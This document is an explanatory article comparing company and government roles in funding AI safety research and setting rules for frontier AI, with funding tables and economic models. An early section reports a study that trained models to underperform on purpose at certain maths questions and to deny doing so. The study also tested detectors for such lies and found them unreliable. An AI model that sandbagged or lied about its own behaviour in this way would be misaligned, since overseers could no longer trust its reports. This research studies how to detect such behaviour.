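# Who should fund AI safety research and set the rules: technology companies or governments

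## What safety research, guidelines and scrutiny involve, and who could provide them

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, measure their dangers and prevent serious harm. Much of it concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies do a good deal of the research and have written many of the rules they follow. Governments have set up testing institutes and passed some laws, and philanthropists fund researchers who work for neither companies nor governments. People disagree about this division of work. Some would leave most of it to the industry, while others want binding public rules, or want the companies to pay for work they do not control.

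The disagreement covers three jobs: funding and carrying out the research, writing rules for developers, and examining the companies' models and claims. An organization that is well suited to one job may be poorly suited to another.

### Research, rules and scrutiny

One research project at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models and funding safety research, was about lie detectors for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors. They define a lie as a false statement from a model that believes the opposite, so they needed models whose beliefs they could check. In one set of tests, they instructed 31 freely downloadable models to give wrong answers to trivia questions that the models otherwise got right. In another, they trained 13 models to have a hidden habit,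 such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions written in English. These models described the habit in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

Three of the detectors use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, their median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell to 0.50–0.65 on lies they were trained to tell. The remaining detector, a second AI model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found an error in the published code of an earlier detector, and correcting it reduced the share of lies the detector caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

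Nobody has to act on results like these unless a rule requires it, such as a rule on when developers must test a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes basing this duty on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand, because people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer normally has to evaluate a model for serious risks if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

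The US federal government has so far relied on requests. President Trump asked companies in an executive order to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. The administration completed a voluntary framework for evaluating such models in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without breaking the law, and outsiders cannot judge whether companies are following this one while it is unpublished.

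Scrutiny means checking a particular company's models and claims, or how its products affect the people who use them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the argument and judged that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from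 METR's own tests.

### Why the jobs may go undone, or go badly

Economists have a general reason to doubt that a market will supply enough safety. A company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than it would if it had to count everyone's. How much more depends on how large the outside losses are, and nobody has a good figure for that for AI. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, applied the same reasoning to AI when he told the Associated Press that he thinks a race among frontier developers drives unsafe decisions and the American public bears the costs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

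Safety research can also be a public good, meaning that everyone can use it without using it up and its producer cannot easily keep others from using it. The lie-detection project is an example, because Cooney and colleagues released their data, trained models and detectors for any developer to use for free. If a project cost $10 million and saved each of five companies $4 million, the companies would save $20 million in total, but none would save enough to justify paying for it alone, and each would do best if the others paid. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider how far this framework applies to AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. The framework does not fit all safety research. A company can keep a finding secret, and it has a private reason to fund work that makes its own product more reliable,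 because that also attracts customers.

Scrutiny faces a different difficulty, information asymmetry. Frontier companies know more about their models than anyone overseeing them, and they largely decide how much an overseer sees. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave much deeper access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

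METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. METR knew much more than before, but the public still had to take much of the case on trust. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

An overseer that depends on companies for knowledge may come to adopt their opinions. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, does not require bribery. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, an essay from before the EU passed its AI Act, Wong describes how policymakers who lack technical skill rely on industry for expertise and then feel pressure to leave the decisions to industry as well.

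Politicians can also threaten an examiner's independence. The US government's body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has apparently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The request bears on whether outsiders can trust the center's results, even though it isn't capture by industry.

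### Six arrangements, from private to public

Rules and scrutiny can come from a single company, from a state agency or from several kinds of body in between.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | The company | The company | Its staff and any reviewers it invites | Nobody directly; customers and investors may leave |
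| Joint voluntary commitments | The companies, often with a government | Each company, for its own part | Each company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody by law; a company may lose its reputation |
| Unsupervised industry body | The members | The members, through fees | The body or its auditors | The body, by expelling a member or withdrawing a certificate |
| Supervised self-regulatory organization | The body, with an agency's approval | The members, through fees | The body, under the agency's eye | The body, with fines and bans; the agency can step in |
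| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the goals, and the private regulators write the detail | Developers, as paying clients | The private regulator | The private regulator; government can withdraw its license |
| Direct rules by an agency | Legislators and the agency | Taxpayers, or companies through levies | The agency, or auditors it approves | The agency and the courts |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic both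 set the threshold and judges when it has met it. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it might soon do so. In its amended filing of November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July low but found it plausible that those models had already passed an early-warning threshold.

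In joint commitments, several companies make the same promises. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding" and predicted that the signers would police each other. When a commitment is only morally binding, the main penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation.

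Companies can also form a permanent industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. The Forum promotes good practice but does not fine anyone. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) describes how private organizations could do more by issuing enforceable rulebooks, conducting audits and imposing sanctions through membership, certification and access to markets. Gavoor regards antitrust law as the main limit on such organizations, since an agreement among rivals to hold back can look like a cartel.

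The other limit of an industry body is that it cannot reach a company that stays out, or a person who modifies a freely downloadable model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. It treats three of its measures as blocked under self-regulation because they need a trusted outsider to certify that a company is telling the truth. That verdict assumes the industry has no independent certifier, so it does not count against an industry body that employs one.

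A supervised self-regulatory organization avoids the membership problem because the law requires firms to join. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US broker-dealers fund and whose rules bind them. Licensed private regulators would face more competition. In a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private firms to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Because developers might choose the most lenient firm, the government would keep the power to withdraw licenses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists their work among several market-based alternatives to direct regulation but argues for using insurers instead, on the ground that insurance is a mature industry whose own regulation is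 largely a solved problem.

An agency with legal powers can compel unwilling developers to take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists four kinds of duty such an agency might impose: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing physical and computer security, reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and sharing safety test results. These powers mostly apply only within the agency's own country. Wong warns that companies may choose the most favorable jurisdiction, and that governments may then loosen their rules to attract investment.

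### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Most of these arrangements are still proposals where frontier AI is concerned. The events so far have alternated between promises and law.

- July 2023: Seven US companies promise the White House that they will test their models, partly with outside experts, before releasing them.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit and launches the institute that later becomes UK AISI.
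- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties for general-purpose models to follow a year later.
- January 2025: Trump revokes an order under which President Biden had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
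- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law that obliges large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.
- August 2026: The Trump administration completes its voluntary framework for evaluating new models.
- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a document that, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

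### Paying and directing

Those who pay for safety work need not direct it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the accord's signers have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies will thus pay for scrutiny on a timetable they agreed with the government, although the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Taxing developers to fund research chosen by a public agency would further separate funding from control.

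Companies can also control publicly funded testing. Taxpayers fund CAISI, but where a company shares its models voluntarily, it decides what the government's testers see and when. Wong notes that industry principles sometimes become legislation, which may then keep priorities that suited the companies.

Some writers recommend deliberately dividing oversight between private and public bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have private auditors do most of the checking while public authorities set and enforce the rules, as in financial auditing. It argues that governments would struggle with the speed and complexity of frontier development, and that the split would prevent any single institution from controlling all oversight. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that no organization controls the whole chain from the model through the computing to the final use. It favors having several partly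 independent centers watch one another, including developers, government buyers and large investors. Gavoor likewise suggests that federal agencies could reinforce an industry body's standards through their purchasing decisions.

Dividing this work among different organizations makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a company hires an auditor under rules that an agency approved, and the auditor misses a dangerous flaw, the company, the auditor and the agency can each blame the other two.

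## Who pays for AI safety research now

Philanthropists are the largest known funders of AI safety research outside the technology companies. The biggest of them committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Governments spend much less, at least on work labeled AI safety. The companies may well spend more than philanthropists and governments combined, but they publish too little about their spending for outsiders to know.

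All of these sums are recent. By one estimate, the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, less than Coefficient Giving now gives to some single projects.

### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million. These figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and setting up organizations). *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the organization's 2025 giving to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, at just over $1 billion. Its AI safety commitments alone should match that in 2026.

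A few large grants account for much of the growth. Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of models that might deceive their developers, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Because these are commitments, the yearly totals probably exceed what the recipients spend in the same year.

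More money would not necessarily lead to more research. Coefficient Giving says its growth is limited mainly by its staff's time, and it thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It is also preparing for many new donors, though it does not know how much they will give or when.

Figures for the other funders are rougher. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. An August 2026 estimate puts its 2026 total at about $350 million, but the method was crude. The estimate is double the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about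 $35 million and plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million and may give twice that in 2026. Several smaller funds each expect to give $20 million or less.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. It has pledged $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), the foundation had not said by December 2025 how quickly it would pay this out, and its first round of grants went to more than 200 organizations. About six months later, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. The program covers engineered pandemics,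 cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not say how much each area would get, so model safety could receive most of the money or very little.

One estimate puts the foundation's 2026 funding for AI safety at $250 million, but it is extrapolated from that $130 million and from the foundation's plans for all causes. Much of the foundation's money is for other causes, including an initial $250 million pledged to help workers and economies cope with AI (Quartz, 2026) and more than $125 million for health data, announced in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

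The philanthropic figures add up to roughly $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 sum, so the field depends heavily on one organization and the couple behind it. Both sums count some money twice, because funders give to each other. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making its own grants this year.

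The 2026 sum is also mostly planned funding, which may not be paid out. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave somewhere between $19 million and $32 million to AI safety. Its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return their grants.

### Governments

Britain publishes the clearest government figures. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give UK AISI £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain the institute's current operations. DSIT cautions that these figures are a guide and that its final spending may differ.

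In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI £120 million on top of its planned funding, but set no period for spending it. If UK AISI spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the new money at $161 million, almost exactly what Coefficient Giving gave to Resolution. At the same exchange rate, the institute's planned budget for 2026/27 is about $80 million.

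Some of this British money reaches outside researchers. In March 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as the misuse of AI. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which also makes grants, started that July with about £15 million. The British government did not provide the whole sum, because the project's partners included the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

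The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, has a budget of £220 million in 2026/27. This is much larger than UK AISI's budget, but most of it is unrelated to AI safety. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, is worth about $74 million over several years.

Other governments have made smaller commitments. Canada has committed about $36.5 million to its safety institute and Australia about $19.7 million to its own. The EU's AI Office has budgeted about $9.8 million for evaluating models. In the United States, the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, received $10 million in 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

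Governments may have announced more money for AI safety than philanthropists did in 2023. That year Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became UK AISI, and several other countries set up institutes soon afterwards. Some people who track the field have concluded that government funding overtook philanthropy around then, but their data count multi-year programs as single sums and omit much philanthropic giving. For example, the data include about $28 million from Coefficient Giving for technical safety in 2024, while the organization itself reports $168 million for a wider category.

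The claim does not hold for 2025. Even if every government program above had spent its entire multi-year budget in that year, on top of UK AISI's £66 million, the total would be about $260 million, well below Coefficient Giving's $351 million. In 2026 the gap is wider. A broader count of public money might change this result, because governments fund much university research on reliable software and computer security that isn't counted as AI safety. These figures also leave out China, where public spending on AI safety is hard to establish.

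### Companies

Frontier companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety research, so people have tried counting staff. For a September 2025 count, a researcher listed organizations, looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The total was the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety worldwide and about 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

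Other researchers criticized the method. It counts people at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics, and one critic thought it overlooked Chinese institutes in particular. It also overcounts. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of the center's work was relevant. Apart Research is listed twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

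The count includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These may be its least reliable figures, since outsiders cannot see how a company's employees divide their time. A 2023 calculation assumed that a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year, roughly twice the salary. At that rate, a crude estimate for all 90 people is $54 million a year. The true figure is probably much higher, because pay has risen and the method allows little for computing, which can be the largest expense in research on big models.

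Grant records also suggest that much safety research is funded by someone other than grantmakers. Grants specifically for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, total only about $1 million over the years, yet researchers published about 657 papers in its main areas in 2025 alone. General grants to their organizations supported some of these researchers, but many worked for a company or university. Investors also fund some safety work, and have put about $268 million into startups such as Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Protect AI, a security company. Tallies of safety funding normally leave this money out because investors expect a return.

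The companies' funding for outsiders is easier to see, and it is small. The main example of pooled funding, in which several companies pay into a common fund so that none pays its chosen researcher directly, is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It started in 2023 with a little over $10 million from the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists. It awarded $4 million in November 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025, mostly for ways to test whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks and how they behave as agents. Companies also make grants on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for a scientific network that studies how AI affects children.

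In October 2026, Anthropic made a far larger promise, committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. VandeHei and Allen calculated in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) that 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. If $2 trillion were also the baseline and the company grew to $3 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or $210 billion.

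Anthropic has not earmarked any of this for safety research. It says the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, including workers who lose out because of AI. It plans to keep its own safety research inside the company. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic will also control how the money is spent. Including separate pledges by founders and employees, VandeHei and Allen estimate that roughly 20% of Anthropic is set aside for the public good. Some of that could reach safety researchers through other foundations. If it does, a growing part of what counts as philanthropy will depend on the share price of a frontier company, as the OpenAI Foundation's wealth already does.

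### What counts as safety spending

Even if every company disclosed its spending, the total would depend on what people counted as safety research. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, then trains the first to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work because they wanted AI systems to learn what people want without anyone having to write a formula for it.

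The method and its later variants are now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. They can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon, and they also train it to follow instructions well enough for people to pay for it. A company could therefore defend counting all of the cost as safety work, or none of it. Anthropic says its in-house activities, including safety research, have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

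Spending on society's defenses raises a similar problem. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against AI-driven cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The money covers AI tools, training and technical help. It may prevent serious harm, which is one purpose of safety research, but little of it seems to fund research, and it also supplies potential customers with AI products. Zaremba argues for this wider view of safety. OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, which Zaremba now considers only one part of what society needs.

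Estimates can vary greatly with the definition of AI safety research. A 2023 estimate of the value of universities' contribution to AI safety ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much research it included from academics outside the established safety community.

The figures for 2026 show the same thing on a larger scale. A fairly narrow total would take the philanthropic estimates without the OpenAI Foundation and add UK AISI's planned budget, which comes to about $1.6 billion. A broad total could add:

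- $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program;
- $1 billion for OpenAI's cyberdefense effort;
- $450 million that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic have committed to the effects of AI on work and the economy;
- $150 million that Coefficient Giving has granted for biosecurity so far this year;
- about $400 million for the biosecurity and cyber programs that HM Treasury announced alongside UK AISI's new money.

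That brings the total to about $3.9 billion. Several of these are multi-year pledges, so neither total measures spending in 2026. Even the narrower total overstates research funding, because it includes fieldbuilding and data collection.

Neither total includes the companies' in-house work, which could exceed all other funding. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One percent of revenue at that rate would be about $670 million a year, more than all the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Anthropic could probably reach that figure easily if it counted training models to follow instructions, security and misuse filters as safety work. A proposal to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety would therefore need an agreed definition of safety work before anyone could enforce it, as would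 a pledge like OpenAI's in 2023 to give safety work 20% of its computing power.

By any definition, funding for independent research is small compared with the companies' resources. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about ten times the narrow total for all of 2026. Roughly every 75 minutes, the company took in as much as the AI Safety Fund has awarded in its history. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, some 500 times the narrow total. This comparison is loose because the commitments stretch over years and much of the computing will serve customers. Some of it will also go to safety research, but Anthropic does not report how much.

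### The main figures

The table converts sterling at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34 to the pound. Some rows overlap, and the table mixes yearly spending with multi-year commitments, so the rows do not add up to a meaningful total.

| Source | Amount | Period | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million; over $1 billion expected | 2025; 2026 | Good for 2025: its own figure, but for commitments |
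| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million; about $350 million expected | 2025; 2026 | Fair for 2025; the 2026 figure doubles half a year's growth |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | About $250 million expected | 2026 | Poor: a guess that includes biosecurity, cyberdefense and young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million; $100 million planned | 2025; 2026 | Fair |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million; $20–40 million planned | 2025; 2026 | Fair |
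| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million; about $20 million expected | 2025; 2026 | Fair for 2025; the 2026 figure is an estimate |
| UK AISI | £66 million ($89 million); £60 million ($80 million) | 2025/26; 2026/27 | Good: official plans, before the extra £120 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | About $74 million | Several years | Fair: a program budget |
| Canada's safety institute | About $36.5 million | Several years | Fair: a commitment |
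| Australia's safety institute | About $19.7 million | Several years | Fair: a commitment |
| NSF safety program | $20 million | 2023–24 | Good, but a quarter came from philanthropy |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | $10 million | 2024 | Fair, but out of date |
| EU AI Office, evaluations | About $9.8 million | Several years | Fair: a budget |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2 million | Two rounds, 2024 and 2025 | Good: grants awarded |
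| Safety staff at four frontier companies | About $54 million | 2025 | Very poor: a rough headcount at an assumed cost, with little computing |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | From October 2026 | Awaiting stockholders' approval; not earmarked for safety research |

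## The case for making the companies pay

Frontier companies take in far more money than anyone gives to independent safety research. People who want the companies to pay for that research point to this wealth, but they also argue that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should pay to reduce it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn that companies and governments may otherwise cut corners on safety, keep the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences.

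The companies also have a practical advantage, because they already have the unreleased models, the freedom to retrain them and the computing power that much safety research needs. They also employ the people who built the models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), notes that Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and internal use. Anthropic could move some of that to safety research without waiting for a grant or a vote. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) adds that companies can act faster than regulators and can probably find cheaper ways to reduce risk.

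The companies could support safety research without doing all of it themselves, by giving outside researchers money, or computing time and access to models.

### Why a company left alone spends too little

Suppose a company has a probability p0 of causing a catastrophic accident in the coming year, and that spending s on safety lowers this to p0·exp(−s/k). The constant k measures how expensive safety is: each additional k dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If an accident would cost the company L, its total expected cost is

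s + p0·L·exp(−s/k).

The company does best by spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of its expected loss, which happens at s = k·ln(p0·L/k). Society bears the whole harm, H, so the best amount for society is k·ln(p0·H/k). The difference is k·ln(H/L).

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) applies a model of this kind to an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an AI model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The developer is worth $800 billion. Baker assumes that losing half of this would bankrupt it, so damage beyond $400 billion doesn't affect its decisions. If p0 is 1% and k is $1 billion, the company spends about $1.4 billion on safety, while the best amount for society is $3.9 billion. The company's spending cuts the risk to 0.25%, and the larger amount would cut it to 0.02%. The extra $2.5 billion would prevent $11.5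 billion of expected harm.

The values of p0 and k are only illustrative. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 and much cheaper safety measures, Baker calculates $13.3 million for the company and $35.2 million for society. These sums are about a hundredth of the earlier ones, but their ratio is similar. The table changes one input at a time, using Friedman's figures for the costs of Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

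| Change to the example | Company spends ($ billion) | Society wants ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Harm of $125 billion, as from Katrina | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harm of $16 trillion, as from the pandemic | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Company can lose $1 trillion | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Company has an even chance of escaping payment | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Initial risk of 0.2% | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
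| Safety costs half as much (k = $0.5 billion) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The gap between what a company would spend on safety and what society would want it to spend arises only when a disaster does more harm than the company can pay for, or when the company can avoid paying. A company can rationally spend nothing on a risk that society would pay billions to reduce, as the row with an initial risk of 0.2% shows. The gap grows slowly with the size of the harm, but it is proportional to k, and nobody has a good estimate of k.

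The model also assumes that the company knows its own risk, cares only about expected profit, and can spend on safety without delaying its products. It assumes that a dollar of safety research gives the same protection whoever spends it, and that the protection lasts only for the year the money is spent. Executives who fear a catastrophe for reasons beyond lost profit would spend more than the model predicts, and those who underestimate the risk would spend less.

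Counting lives as well as property gives much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value people place on their own survival, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Most of Jones's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. The result depends on how effective the spending is, which Jones has to assume.

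### Shared findings and races

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and guesses that they wouldn't. This is only an intuition, but companies have at least two other reasons to spend too little.

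Published findings are a public good, which rivals can use for free. If five companies each faced the risk in the example and could use all the others' research, none would gain by spending more once their combined spending reached $1.4 billion. The best total for society would be $5.5 billion, because each dollar would reduce all five risks. Trout expects the shortfall to be worst in exploratory research, such as work on entirely new kinds of AI that would be safe by design, partly because such work costs a lot up front.

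The other reason is that companies are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity toward each other.

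In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. In return it accepts an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(e·n),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

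In this model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the winner. Teams still take the risk because being cautious may let another team win. Making a company liable for more of the harm would therefore help only if the added loss outweighed the prize for coming first.

The model makes the extreme assumptions that one winner takes the whole prize and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the firms are level, both can pause when their AI is only slightly too advanced for the available safety measures, but they race when it is far too advanced. A race remains possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can, so more money for safety research would not necessarily end a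 race.

The two models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that if two teams know each other's capabilities, the 50% risk above rises to 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on both models, notes that in the newer one hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to slow down together. This is probably because firms that can respond to each other need to see what they are responding to.

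There is less direct evidence about how companies behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. It also finds little evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

### A fixed share of research budgets

The best-known proposal, from Bengio and colleagues, asks major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this funding to be comparable to spending on capabilities, but did not base the figure of a third on a calculation. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

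Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A third of that would be about $1.7 billion, slightly more than the narrow total for philanthropic and UK AISI funding in 2026.

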